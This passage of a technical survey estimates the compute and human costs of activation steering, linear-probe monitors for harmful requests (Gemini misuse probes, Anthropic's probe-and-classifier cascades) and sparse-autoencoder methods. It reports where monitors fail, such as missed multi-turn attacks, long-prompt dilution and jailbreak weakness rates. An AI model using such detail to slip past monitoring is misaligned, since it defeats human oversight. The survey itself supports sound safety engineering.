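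The search costs even less when a program can check the answers, because it needs no judge. Feng and colleagues estimate that a search would take about five minutes on an H100 with 100 samples from a task in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect. With Llama 2 7B, searches on 100 samples averaged 61.0% accuracy over five tasks, compared with 61.3% for full searches and 56.0% without steering. For the uncertainty vector, the team could ask the model to choose between a doubtful and a confident answer. This needs only prefill, so all 35,200 tests would cost about 18 cents at 150 tokens each. The choice may not predict what the model writes freely, so the team would still need to test the final candidates on generated answers.

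Some methods have far more settings to search. PASTA, an older method that changes how strongly the model attends to instructions, requires testing which attention heads respond well. For a model with 1,024 heads, testing each one on 500 examples with 256-token answers would take about 15 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. Zeng and colleagues avoid these tests by calculating each head's contribution to the next token during prefill.

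Training can also replace the search. *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to choose how strongly to steer at each layer of a model that reads both images and text. The network has only 0.14% as many parameters as the model, but training it took eight A100 GPUs and a dataset based on 61,391 images. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote the example answers, and the researchers checked 463 prompts by hand. A search takes much less compute and work for one behaviour, but training becomes worthwhile when a team wants to steer towards many, because the same network can handle descriptions of new ones.

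### Testing for side effects

A vector that produces the desired behaviour can damage other abilities. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) tested PASTA on maths problems that required answers in a set format. At its recommended strength, PASTA raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 79% to 99% but lowered the share of correct answers from 83% to 48%. A search that scored only the format would have chosen this setting.

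Zeng and colleagues' method, V-Steer, makes a model favour system instructions over conflicting user instructions. A simple version raised compliance with system instructions from 7% to 83% in one test with Llama-3.1-8B. The same settings lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. A gentler setting lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points, but compliance fell to 61%. A team has to run a test of general ability at several steering strengths to choose between them.

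Multiple-choice tests take little compute because the model generates almost no text, even though the questions are long. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. With five worked examples before each question, the whole test might come to 10 million tokens, which the example model can process in about seven minutes for 33 cents.

Detecting rare failures takes many more generated answers. When Zeng and colleagues edited all attention heads instead of selected ones, the share of answers that collapsed into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%. At the higher rate, a test of 100 answers would have a 75% chance of containing no failures. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 1,000 answers, which would cost about 45 cents to evaluate with the judge above.

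A team should also test steering on inputs that need no correction. When system and user instructions agreed, V-Steer changed most scores by no more than about three points, but two safety scores fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points. These tests matter because conflicting instructions may be rare in deployment, while the steering would run on every request.

### Running costs by type

Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, while the forward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about four million times as many. Adding vectors at all 32 layers would increase compute by less than a thousandth of a percent.

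The next table gives the extra time for several types of steering. The tests on an A100 and the one on an H100 used a batch size of 1. The SAE figure is a calculation for the example model.

| Type of steering | Model and hardware | Extra time in prefill | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Gemma 2 9B, A100 | 5% (3 milliseconds) | None measurable |
| Scaling up to 100 numbers (AUSteer) | Gemma 2 9B, H100 | About 3% over the whole run | Included in prefill figure |
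| One edit to cached values (V-Steer) | Llama-3.1-8B, H200 | One-time calculation | 1% |
| Full pass through an SAE with 131,072 features | Example model | 13% | 13% |
| Vector from a hypernetwork (HyperSteer) | Gemma 2 9B, A100 | 220% | About 1% |
| New direction for every token (FLAS) | Gemma 2 9B, A100 | 64% | 39% |
| Checking the effect at every token (DIRECTER) | Llama-3.1-8B | One-time ranking of layers | 20% |
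| Changing attention weights | Llama-3.1-8B, H200 | Not measured separately | 140% |

AUSteer, Feng and colleagues' method, looks for individual numbers in the activations that are consistently higher or lower for the good example in each pair than for the other, then scales at most 100 of them. Each sample took 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.45 without steering and 0.47 to 0.50 for two methods that change many more numbers. These differences probably come from the number of places where the software has to interrupt the model. The amount of arithmetic can't explain them, since even 4,096 additions take almost no time.

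Steering with an SAE usually doesn't require running the whole SAE. Strengthening a feature by a fixed amount only requires adding its decoder direction, which is a fixed vector. Jin and colleagues measured almost no delay from doing this. Holding a feature at a set value also requires computing its current value. In an SAE with a separate threshold for each feature, that takes one row of the encoder and about 8,000 FLOP.

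A full pass is necessary if the program replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, or if the SAE keeps only the k largest features and so has to compare them all. The encoder and decoder together then take 4dM FLOP:

4 × 4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁹

This is 13% of the forward pass. Sparse multiplication in the decoder can reduce it to about 7%.

HyperSteer uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output configures another network, to turn a description such as "phrases about time" into a steering vector. Its hypernetwork for Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters, which roughly doubles the memory needed for weights. Prefill takes 3.2 times as long with Gemma 2 9B and 3.5 times as long with Gemma 2 2B, but the added 125 milliseconds occur only once per answer. A 128-token answer takes about 7.4 seconds without steering, and HyperSteer lengthens the whole job by about 3%.

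Jin and colleagues' method, FLAS, also starts from a description, but computes the change separately for every token. A small network moves the activation in three steps, computing a new direction at each. Prefill takes about half as long as with HyperSteer, but the same 128-token answer takes 39% longer than without steering.

Running FLAS's 255-million-parameter network three times should add only about 8% to the compute, so much of the measured delay probably comes from unoptimised code. Jin and colleagues expect optimisation to reduce the delay to between 18 and 22% on the 9-billion-parameter model. The unsteered model was also slow, taking 57 milliseconds per token, although an A100 can fetch its weights in about 9 milliseconds. On a faster server, any delay that stayed the same in milliseconds would be a larger share of the total.

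V-Steer changes value vectors in the KV cache after prefill, when the cache holds one for each prompt token in each head. In selected heads, it multiplies the values for the system instruction by 3.5 and those for the conflicting user instruction by 0.25. The model uses the changed values for later tokens without any further work, so generation took 10.4 milliseconds per token instead of 10.3. Changing the attention weights has a similar effect but took 24.7 milliseconds per token, because the program could not use fast attention software such as FlashAttention.

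DIRECTER, from Kang and Kim, checks at every token whether to steer. It first runs the model normally. If the second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, it keeps the first. Otherwise it runs the model again with more emphasis on the instruction. It accepts the new token only if that token's probability in the unsteered run was at least half that of the top token. If the check fails, it halves the number of steered layers and reruns the model, so one token can need six extra passes in a 32-layer model.

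Most tokens need no extra pass, so the average delay is only 20%. Large batches could lose much of this advantage. If one token in ten needs another pass, a batch of 32 requests will contain at least one such token in 97% of steps. The rest of the batch then has to wait, unless the server can continue those requests separately.

### Serving many steered requests

Software often affects speed more than the type of steering does, as the earlier comparison of NNsight with OrigaMI showed. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes another system built on vLLM and reports speeds 10.8 to 22.3 times those of existing steering frameworks. If that range applied to the search above, writing the answers would take 11 to 22 hours in an older framework instead of one hour. EasySteer also includes ready-made vectors for eight areas of use.

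A research experiment usually applies one vector to every prompt. A public service might receive, at the same time, requests that need different vectors or none. Continuous batching puts all their tokens in one table, so adding a single vector to the whole table would also steer requests that need a different vector or no steering.

A server can apply different steering vectors to requests in the same batch by storing the vectors in a table and giving each row of the batch the number of the vector it needs. Requests without steering get a vector of zeros. In the example model, a thousand vectors for one layer take up 8.2 MB, and a thousand for each of the 32 layers take up 262 MB. Memory is a minor concern, but the server must keep each row matched to the right vector as requests join or leave the batch. A mistake would apply one customer's steering to another customer's request without causing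 an error.

CUDA graphs add another constraint, because a replay repeats the same operations regardless of which requests need steering. The values it reads from memory can change, however, so the server can record the addition in the graph and overwrite the vectors and row numbers before each replay. The addition then runs for every request at every layer that allows steering, even if it only adds zeros. A method such as DIRECTER is harder to include, because the number of passes depends on the result of each one.

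Prefix caching can carry steering from one request into another, a problem that is easy to miss. Many requests start with the same text, such as a long system prompt, so servers keep the KV cache for that text and reuse it. If one request adds a vector after layer 16 of a 32-layer model while the model processes the system prompt, the cached keys and values for layers 17 to 32 will reflect that vector. An unsteered request that reuses them will be partly steered.

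A server can prevent this by storing a separate prefix for each vector and strength. With a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, each copy takes up 262 MB in the example model, so a hundred copies would use 26 GB of GPU memory. Recomputing the prefix for each request avoids the copies but takes 22 GPU-hours per million requests (about $67), far more than adding the vector does.

Steering only the generated tokens lets all requests share one unsteered prefix. This changes the intervention, so the team has to search for the steering strength with only the generated tokens steered. V-Steer can't do this because it changes cached prompt values. The server would have to make a private copy of a shared prefix for each V-Steer request before editing it.

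### Cost compared with prompts and fine-tuning

A team could also ask for the behaviour in the prompt or train the model to show it. To compare the costs, suppose the example model answers a million requests with 256 tokens each. Without steering, this takes 28 GPU-hours at 2,500 tokens per second and costs $85.

Over a million requests, a 100-token instruction adds 100 million tokens of prefill, which cost about $3.30. If the server caches the instruction, the only added compute is the attention to it, which is about 0.16% more, or 14 cents. Jin and colleagues point out that prompts have setup costs too, because AxBench uses GPT-4o mini to write an instruction for each concept. Each call costs a small fraction of a cent. Testing five instructions on 100 prompts each, with the same judge as before, costs about 22 cents.

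For light fine-tuning, the team could use LoRA. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each would take less than a minute of GPU time and cost about 4 cents. Trying nine combinations of training settings and testing each on 100 prompts would bring the total to about 76 cents. Jin and colleagues list a lighter method, ReFT-r1, which trains a small change to the activations. It takes about 666 trillion FLOP per concept, or less than two seconds on an H100.

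| Method | Preparation | Extra cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 100 tokens | $0.22 | $3.30, or $0.14 with a cached prefix |
| Prompt of 2,000 tokens | $0.25 | $67, or about $3 with a cached prefix |
| Fixed vector, two-stage search | $0.90 | About $1 |
| Fixed vector, full search | $16 | About $1 |
| LoRA, nine settings | $0.76 | Nothing if merged into the weights, about $0.40 if separate |
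| FLAS | Up to $44, for all concepts | $33 |

The running overhead for the fixed vector is OrigaMI's 1.2% delay rather than the compute used for the additions, and it assumes that the server can still reuse prefixes during steering. The figure for FLAS is an upper limit based on Jin and colleagues' longest allowed training run, and it excludes the work of writing examples for 16,000 concepts. FLAS needs no separate search for each concept, but after about half a million requests its slower generation would use as much extra compute as a full search.

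Saving compute is rarely a good reason to choose a steering vector over a short prompt. Without prefix caching, a vector found through a full search uses less total compute than the prompt only after nearly 7 million requests, and with caching it never does. Compared with an uncached prompt of 2,000 tokens, the vector uses less after about 230,000 requests. These figures compare only compute, and the methods don't produce equally good results.

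Fine-tuning takes little compute for one behaviour but is less convenient for hundreds. Merging LoRA weights into the model requires a separate 16 GB copy for each behaviour. Storing the weights separately takes about 84 MB per behaviour at a typical size, while a steering vector takes 8 KB. An operator can also change a vector's strength between requests without retraining.

A team has to retest any of these methods when the developer changes the model. An old prompt may still work, in which case the team pays only for the test. If the team uses a vector or LoRA, it will probably also have to prepare a new one.

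## Using probes as monitors in deployment

A monitor reads a model's activations without changing them and flags conversations that show signs of harm. A linear probe can do this for every conversation with almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated the activations. Most of the money goes on checking flagged conversations and on labelled training data.

### What a probe adds to the bill

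A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Applying a probe to an activation with d numbers takes d multiplications and about d additions, or 2d FLOP per token. For one layer of the example model, this gives the earlier figure of about 8,000. A probe that reads all 32 layers takes 262,144 FLOP per token, which is one part in 61,000 of the forward pass.

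The alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every conversation. The table compares the two for a million conversations of 2,000 tokens each. If the answer takes up 256 of the tokens in each conversation, serving all the conversations costs about $143 at the speeds and prices used so far.

| Monitor | FLOP per token | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.04 seconds | Less than $0.01 |
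| Linear probe, all layers | 262,144 | 1.3 seconds | Less than $0.01 |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 2 × 10⁹ | 2.8 hours | $8 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 22 hours | $67 |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 194 hours | $583 |

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost. Here the 8-billion-parameter monitor adds 47%, because it only reads the answers, which is much faster than writing them.

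Extracting the activations from the server costs more than the probe's arithmetic. If extraction slows the server by 1.84%, OrigaMI's average, it adds about $2.60 per million conversations.

### Accuracy compared with language models

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those asking for medical advice. They used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. It also labelled six existing datasets for testing, and the team checked some of these labels by hand.

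The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, which takes about a million times as much compute. A fine-tuned version of that model and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes.

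The results were weaker when false alarms had to be rare. When 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compares probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The researchers trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The better of two simple probes performed about as well as separate models that add 2% to 9% to the guarded model's compute. The researchers put the probe's own overhead at 0.1%, but only as an illustration, because Anthropic does not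 disclose its models' dimensions. For the example model, 0.1% of compute would be about 2,000 times the arithmetic of a single-layer probe.

The researchers also tried a middle option that reuses the guarded model's computation up to the last layer and then runs a second copy of that layer, retrained as a classifier. With an illustrative overhead of 4.25%, it performed about as well as a separate model that adds 25%.

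A probe can also score each token while the model is still writing. A separate monitoring model has to run at least one forward pass of its own before it can produce a score, which can delay the answer.

### Long and unfamiliar conversations

A probe gives a score for every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one decision. Averaging them is simplest, but it fails on long inputs. If a harmful request takes up 500 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, averaging dilutes its signal 1,800-fold.

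Kramár and colleagues measured this with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on short and very long ones. The last column of the table is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | Weighted error |
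|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

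The second probe uses the highest moving average in the prompt, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score of a harmful passage. But a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to score a harmless passage highly, which explains its false alarms.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Training it on long prompts fixed most of its failures but cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The team got nearly the same result by training only on short prompts, averaging within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. This adds little arithmetic, and the team estimates that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

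Conversations whose harmful purpose emerges over several turns remained difficult to detect. The windowed probe missed 26% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were of this kind, so adding more might help. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work.

### Checking only what the probe flags

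In a two-stage design, a probe screens every conversation and passes a fraction f to a more expensive model. The expected cost per conversation is:

expected cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the second model

The probe's arithmetic is negligible, so the cost is nearly proportional to f. For the same million conversations, the second stage costs:

| Share flagged | 8-billion-parameter checker | 70-billion-parameter checker |
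|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.67 | $6 |
| 5.5% | $3.70 | $32 |
| 10% | $6.70 | $58 |
| 100% | $67 | $583 |

If the probe flags 5.5% of traffic, checking the flagged traffic with a 70-billion-parameter model takes less than half the compute of having an 8-billion-parameter model read everything. If it flags 1%, checking that traffic with the 8-billion-parameter model takes less compute than is lost to the server slowdown estimated above.

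Flagging fewer conversations saves compute but can let more harmful ones through. If the system passes everything the probe doesn't flag, the checker can't catch what the probe missed. When a probe catches 95% of harmful conversations and the checker confirms 90% of those, the system catches about 86% overall. Teams therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms, since each one only leads to a second reading.

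McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of conversations worked as well as using Llama alone on all of them. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes. Where harm is rare, the median conversation is harmless, so an operator would need a different rule for choosing which conversations to send.

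Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The paper gives the share sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the saving is uncertain.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which starts with a linear score and computes more complex terms only if that score is uncertain. This cascade often matched the full probe while using only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

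### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's first system used separate language models to screen prompts and answers. Anthropic estimated the overhead from the token counts of 1,000 real exchanges (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The screening increased compute by an estimated 23.7% (Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*).

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three successors. In the last, a linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier:

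final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a probe with a classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In an earlier test, the two together did better than either alone, and better than two classifiers.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. To avoid training the probe to flag harmless beginnings, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most training weight to the positions that scored highest for harm. In deployment, a moving average replaces the 16-token window, so the server stores only one number per conversation.

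The next table compares the four systems. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses outside testers found per thousand attempts.

| System | Compute relative to the first | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
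| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The expected-cost formula explains the last saving. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger one on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that total. Replacing it with a probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to 0.055, ignoring the probe's own compute. This is about an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

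If the original overhead was 23.7%, 3.5% of it is about 0.8% of the guarded model's compute, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports. The evidence on accuracy is less precise because the last system's weakness rate is based on one successful attempt in about 198,000. The true rate could easily be twice as high. The last system also refused more requests than the two before it.

Other monitoring in use takes more compute than probes. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all external use of tools by its Astra model for misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI says this takes significant compute.

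### Labels, new model versions and false alarms

Fitting a probe takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one A100, and their whole project used about $7,000 of compute, including failed experiments. Good training examples can cost more than the compute, and each new kind of harm requires its own set. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the 1,928 short attack prompts used to train Google's probes. At five minutes per prompt and $100 per hour, that work would cost about $16,000.

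Synthetic examples are cheaper, but may not resemble real conversations. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, adding just 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probes' accuracy. With more, the probes overtook the best prompted language model. The team didn't give its fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, which might have improved them too.

When the developer changes the model, a team has to retest its probe and probably refit it, as with a steering vector. A separate classifier can often stay in place because it reads text. The team can reuse the probe's labelled examples if it kept the original text. Running 70,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each through the example model takes 47 minutes of GPU time and costs about $2.30.

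Storing those activations would take 573 GB for one layer and 18 TB for all 32. This difference explains why Google's team, which read one layer, recommends storing activations, while Anthropic's team, which read all layers, found it faster to recompute them during training.

Retesting takes much more human time than refitting. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's last system, which would cost about $174,000 at $100 per hour. Anthropic paid rewards of up to $35,000 for successful attacks instead of an hourly rate. Such tests also have to cover the serving software, because of the silent recording errors described earlier.

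False alarms become a problem when harm is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 43% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 43 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 230 would be correct. Having people spend a minute on each flagged conversation would cost about $16,700, while using the 8-billion-parameter checker to check them all would cost 67 cents.

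Even after a second stage, human review remains the largest expense. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 refusals. Having people review each one for a minute would cost about $830, more than having a 70-billion-parameter model read every conversation in the example.

False alarms also affect some users far more than others. Google's windowed probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, so a security professional would trigger it nearly ten times as often as other users. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes and changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency".

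## Whether the expensive methods earn their cost

Training, labelling and checking a set of dictionaries can cost tens of thousands of dollars. When researchers can name in advance the concept they want to detect or control, probes and prompts have outperformed dictionaries in most direct comparisons, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, but there is little evidence so far that dictionaries find things cheaper methods miss.

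### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison uses a task people would want done even if interpretability didn't exist, such as flagging harmful requests. Achieving low reconstruction error doesn't qualify, because it is useful only to someone who already wants a dictionary of features.

When two methods are compared, the one that needs less compute and engineering should get the same labelled examples, access to the text and amount of tuning as the other. Small choices can change the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B that reported a gain of 37.2 points with one prompt template and 3.0 points with another.

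The comparison should also count preparation, work per question, computation per token and human time. With equal budgets, the money spent on a dictionary would go to the cheap method instead, for example to pay for more labelled examples. The studies below all used existing dictionaries and left out the cost of training them, which favours the dictionaries.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

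*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods at two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. In the detection test, methods had to recognise texts containing the concept. The steering test used the 0-to-2 scale described in the section on steering.

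| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Using the examples to choose the feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the published labels were probably poor. Choosing the feature this way didn't improve steering. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts about as well as the best SAE method, which suggests that the detection test was easy. The results may not apply to subtle concepts such as deception.

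A simple steering vector, the difference between average activations, beat the SAE at steering on about 59% of concepts, but it too scored far below prompting.

Wu and colleagues generated each example for less than $0.00006, so learning a concept costs about a cent, including the forward passes. In the one-GPU procedure described earlier, a dictionary for one layer of the example model costs $11 to train and $13 to label. For the same $24, a team could learn about 2,400 concepts that it chose itself. A team that needs only a few hundred known concepts would therefore spend less by generating examples, and in this test it would also get better detectors.

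A newer benchmark, CLaS-Bench, tests whether steering makes the chat version of the example model answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering vectors scored 84.5 when computed directly from activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### A partial reversal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering from the same family of dictionaries by changing how they labelled the features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which the feature was active, then checked how well that share predicted each tag. They removed rare tags and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

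On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and the SAE scored between 0.14 and 0.19. The features brought their topics into the answers almost as reliably as prompts did, which supports the new labels.

The comparison with LoRA is less certain, because Jørgensen and Hansen reused an older LoRA score that was measured on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that the earlier study used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

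The choice of concepts probably matters more. Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the dictionary represented best. A user who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

This method also loses one of the main advantages of a dictionary, because it requires a large collection of tagged text. Tuning took 400 trial answers per feature (20 strengths on 20 instructions), while the prompts needed no such tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen consider feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than in products. For example, if strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right.

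### Probes built from dictionary features

An ordinary probe reads every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that reads only a few meaningful features might be less likely to do so. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on the example model. Their SAE probes read the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

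The team simulated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average results on new data were slightly worse than without them. Adding SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare.

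The team compared an SAE probe with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on mislabelled training data and unfamiliar test data. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words rather than the concept.

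The result also depended on how much effort went into the ordinary probes. SAE probes beat them on 2.2% of datasets when reading only the last token of a text, and on 19.6% when using the whole text. When the team gave the ordinary probes the whole text as well, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the team found a strong alternative.

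Published studies may also have reached different results partly because some used weak baselines. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the positive results for SAE classifiers on Gemma come from comparisons with probes that read only the last token. They caution that the studies differ in other ways too.

### Google DeepMind's reassessment

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a safety task. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new datasets. Probes on five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on prompts like the training examples but did worse on the new datasets.

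The team suspected that its dictionaries lacked features specific to conversations, so it trained them further on chats. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The reconstructions were missing some of the information, and on unfamiliar prompts a probe trained on them scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations.

The team decided to put less work into fundamental SAE research for the time being, partly because of this experiment. Other groups had also reported poor results for steering, probing and removing knowledge from models, and the team thought good uses would be easier to find if SAEs were a major advance. It still expected SAEs to help with some problems, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. Smith and colleagues also suggested looking for much cheaper training methods, even if they produced somewhat worse dictionaries.

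Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might have failed the same test. The test assumes that a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts, which could be false. Marks also concluded from such results that if an ordinary classifier can do a task without anyone interpreting the model, any kind of interpretability is less necessary for that task than researchers thought.

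### The case for discovery

In all these tests, researchers specified the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains the negative results. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation, so a probe on the original has an advantage. Prompting has an advantage in steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know the concept and are trying to find it.

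Researchers comparing the budgets for probes and dictionaries should consider whether they already know which behaviours to look for. A team can train a probe for sabotage only if it has thought of sabotage and collected examples, and spending more on examples doesn't help with a behaviour that nobody has imagined. A dictionary provides tens of thousands of candidate concepts that the team didn't have to choose, and a program can rank them by how well they predict an outcome.

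Peng and colleagues cite studies that used SAEs this way to find which concepts in a headline predict reader engagement and which concepts in speeches to the US Congress predict the speaker's party. The researcher may already be familiar with a concept without knowing that it is connected to the outcome.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He expects more value from cases where researchers know what they want to remove but can't collect data that isolate it. In the biography task described earlier, for example, a person can find and remove the gender features without any texts labelled by gender.

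But researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases are common, because a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into better data.

### Discoveries that cheaper methods could repeat

SAEs have helped researchers find problems they weren't looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harmful intent.

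Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature for punctuation distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In a dataset for judging grammar, they used another feature to find sentences wrongly labelled as correct. When three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, their majority answer differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them.

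Ordinary probes led to the same discoveries. For the punctuation problem, the team ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset.

These checks show that a cheaper method could have found the problems, but the researchers already knew what the SAE had found. Someone who didn't might have overlooked the punctuation. An SAE also separates several patterns into different features, while a single probe combines them. A better comparison would give each method to people who don't know the answer and record how long they take.

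A discovery also needs testing, because meaningless features can look convincing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers have no list of a model's true features to check against. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Ruling out such false leads adds to the time that discovery takes.

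### Audits of models with planted behaviours

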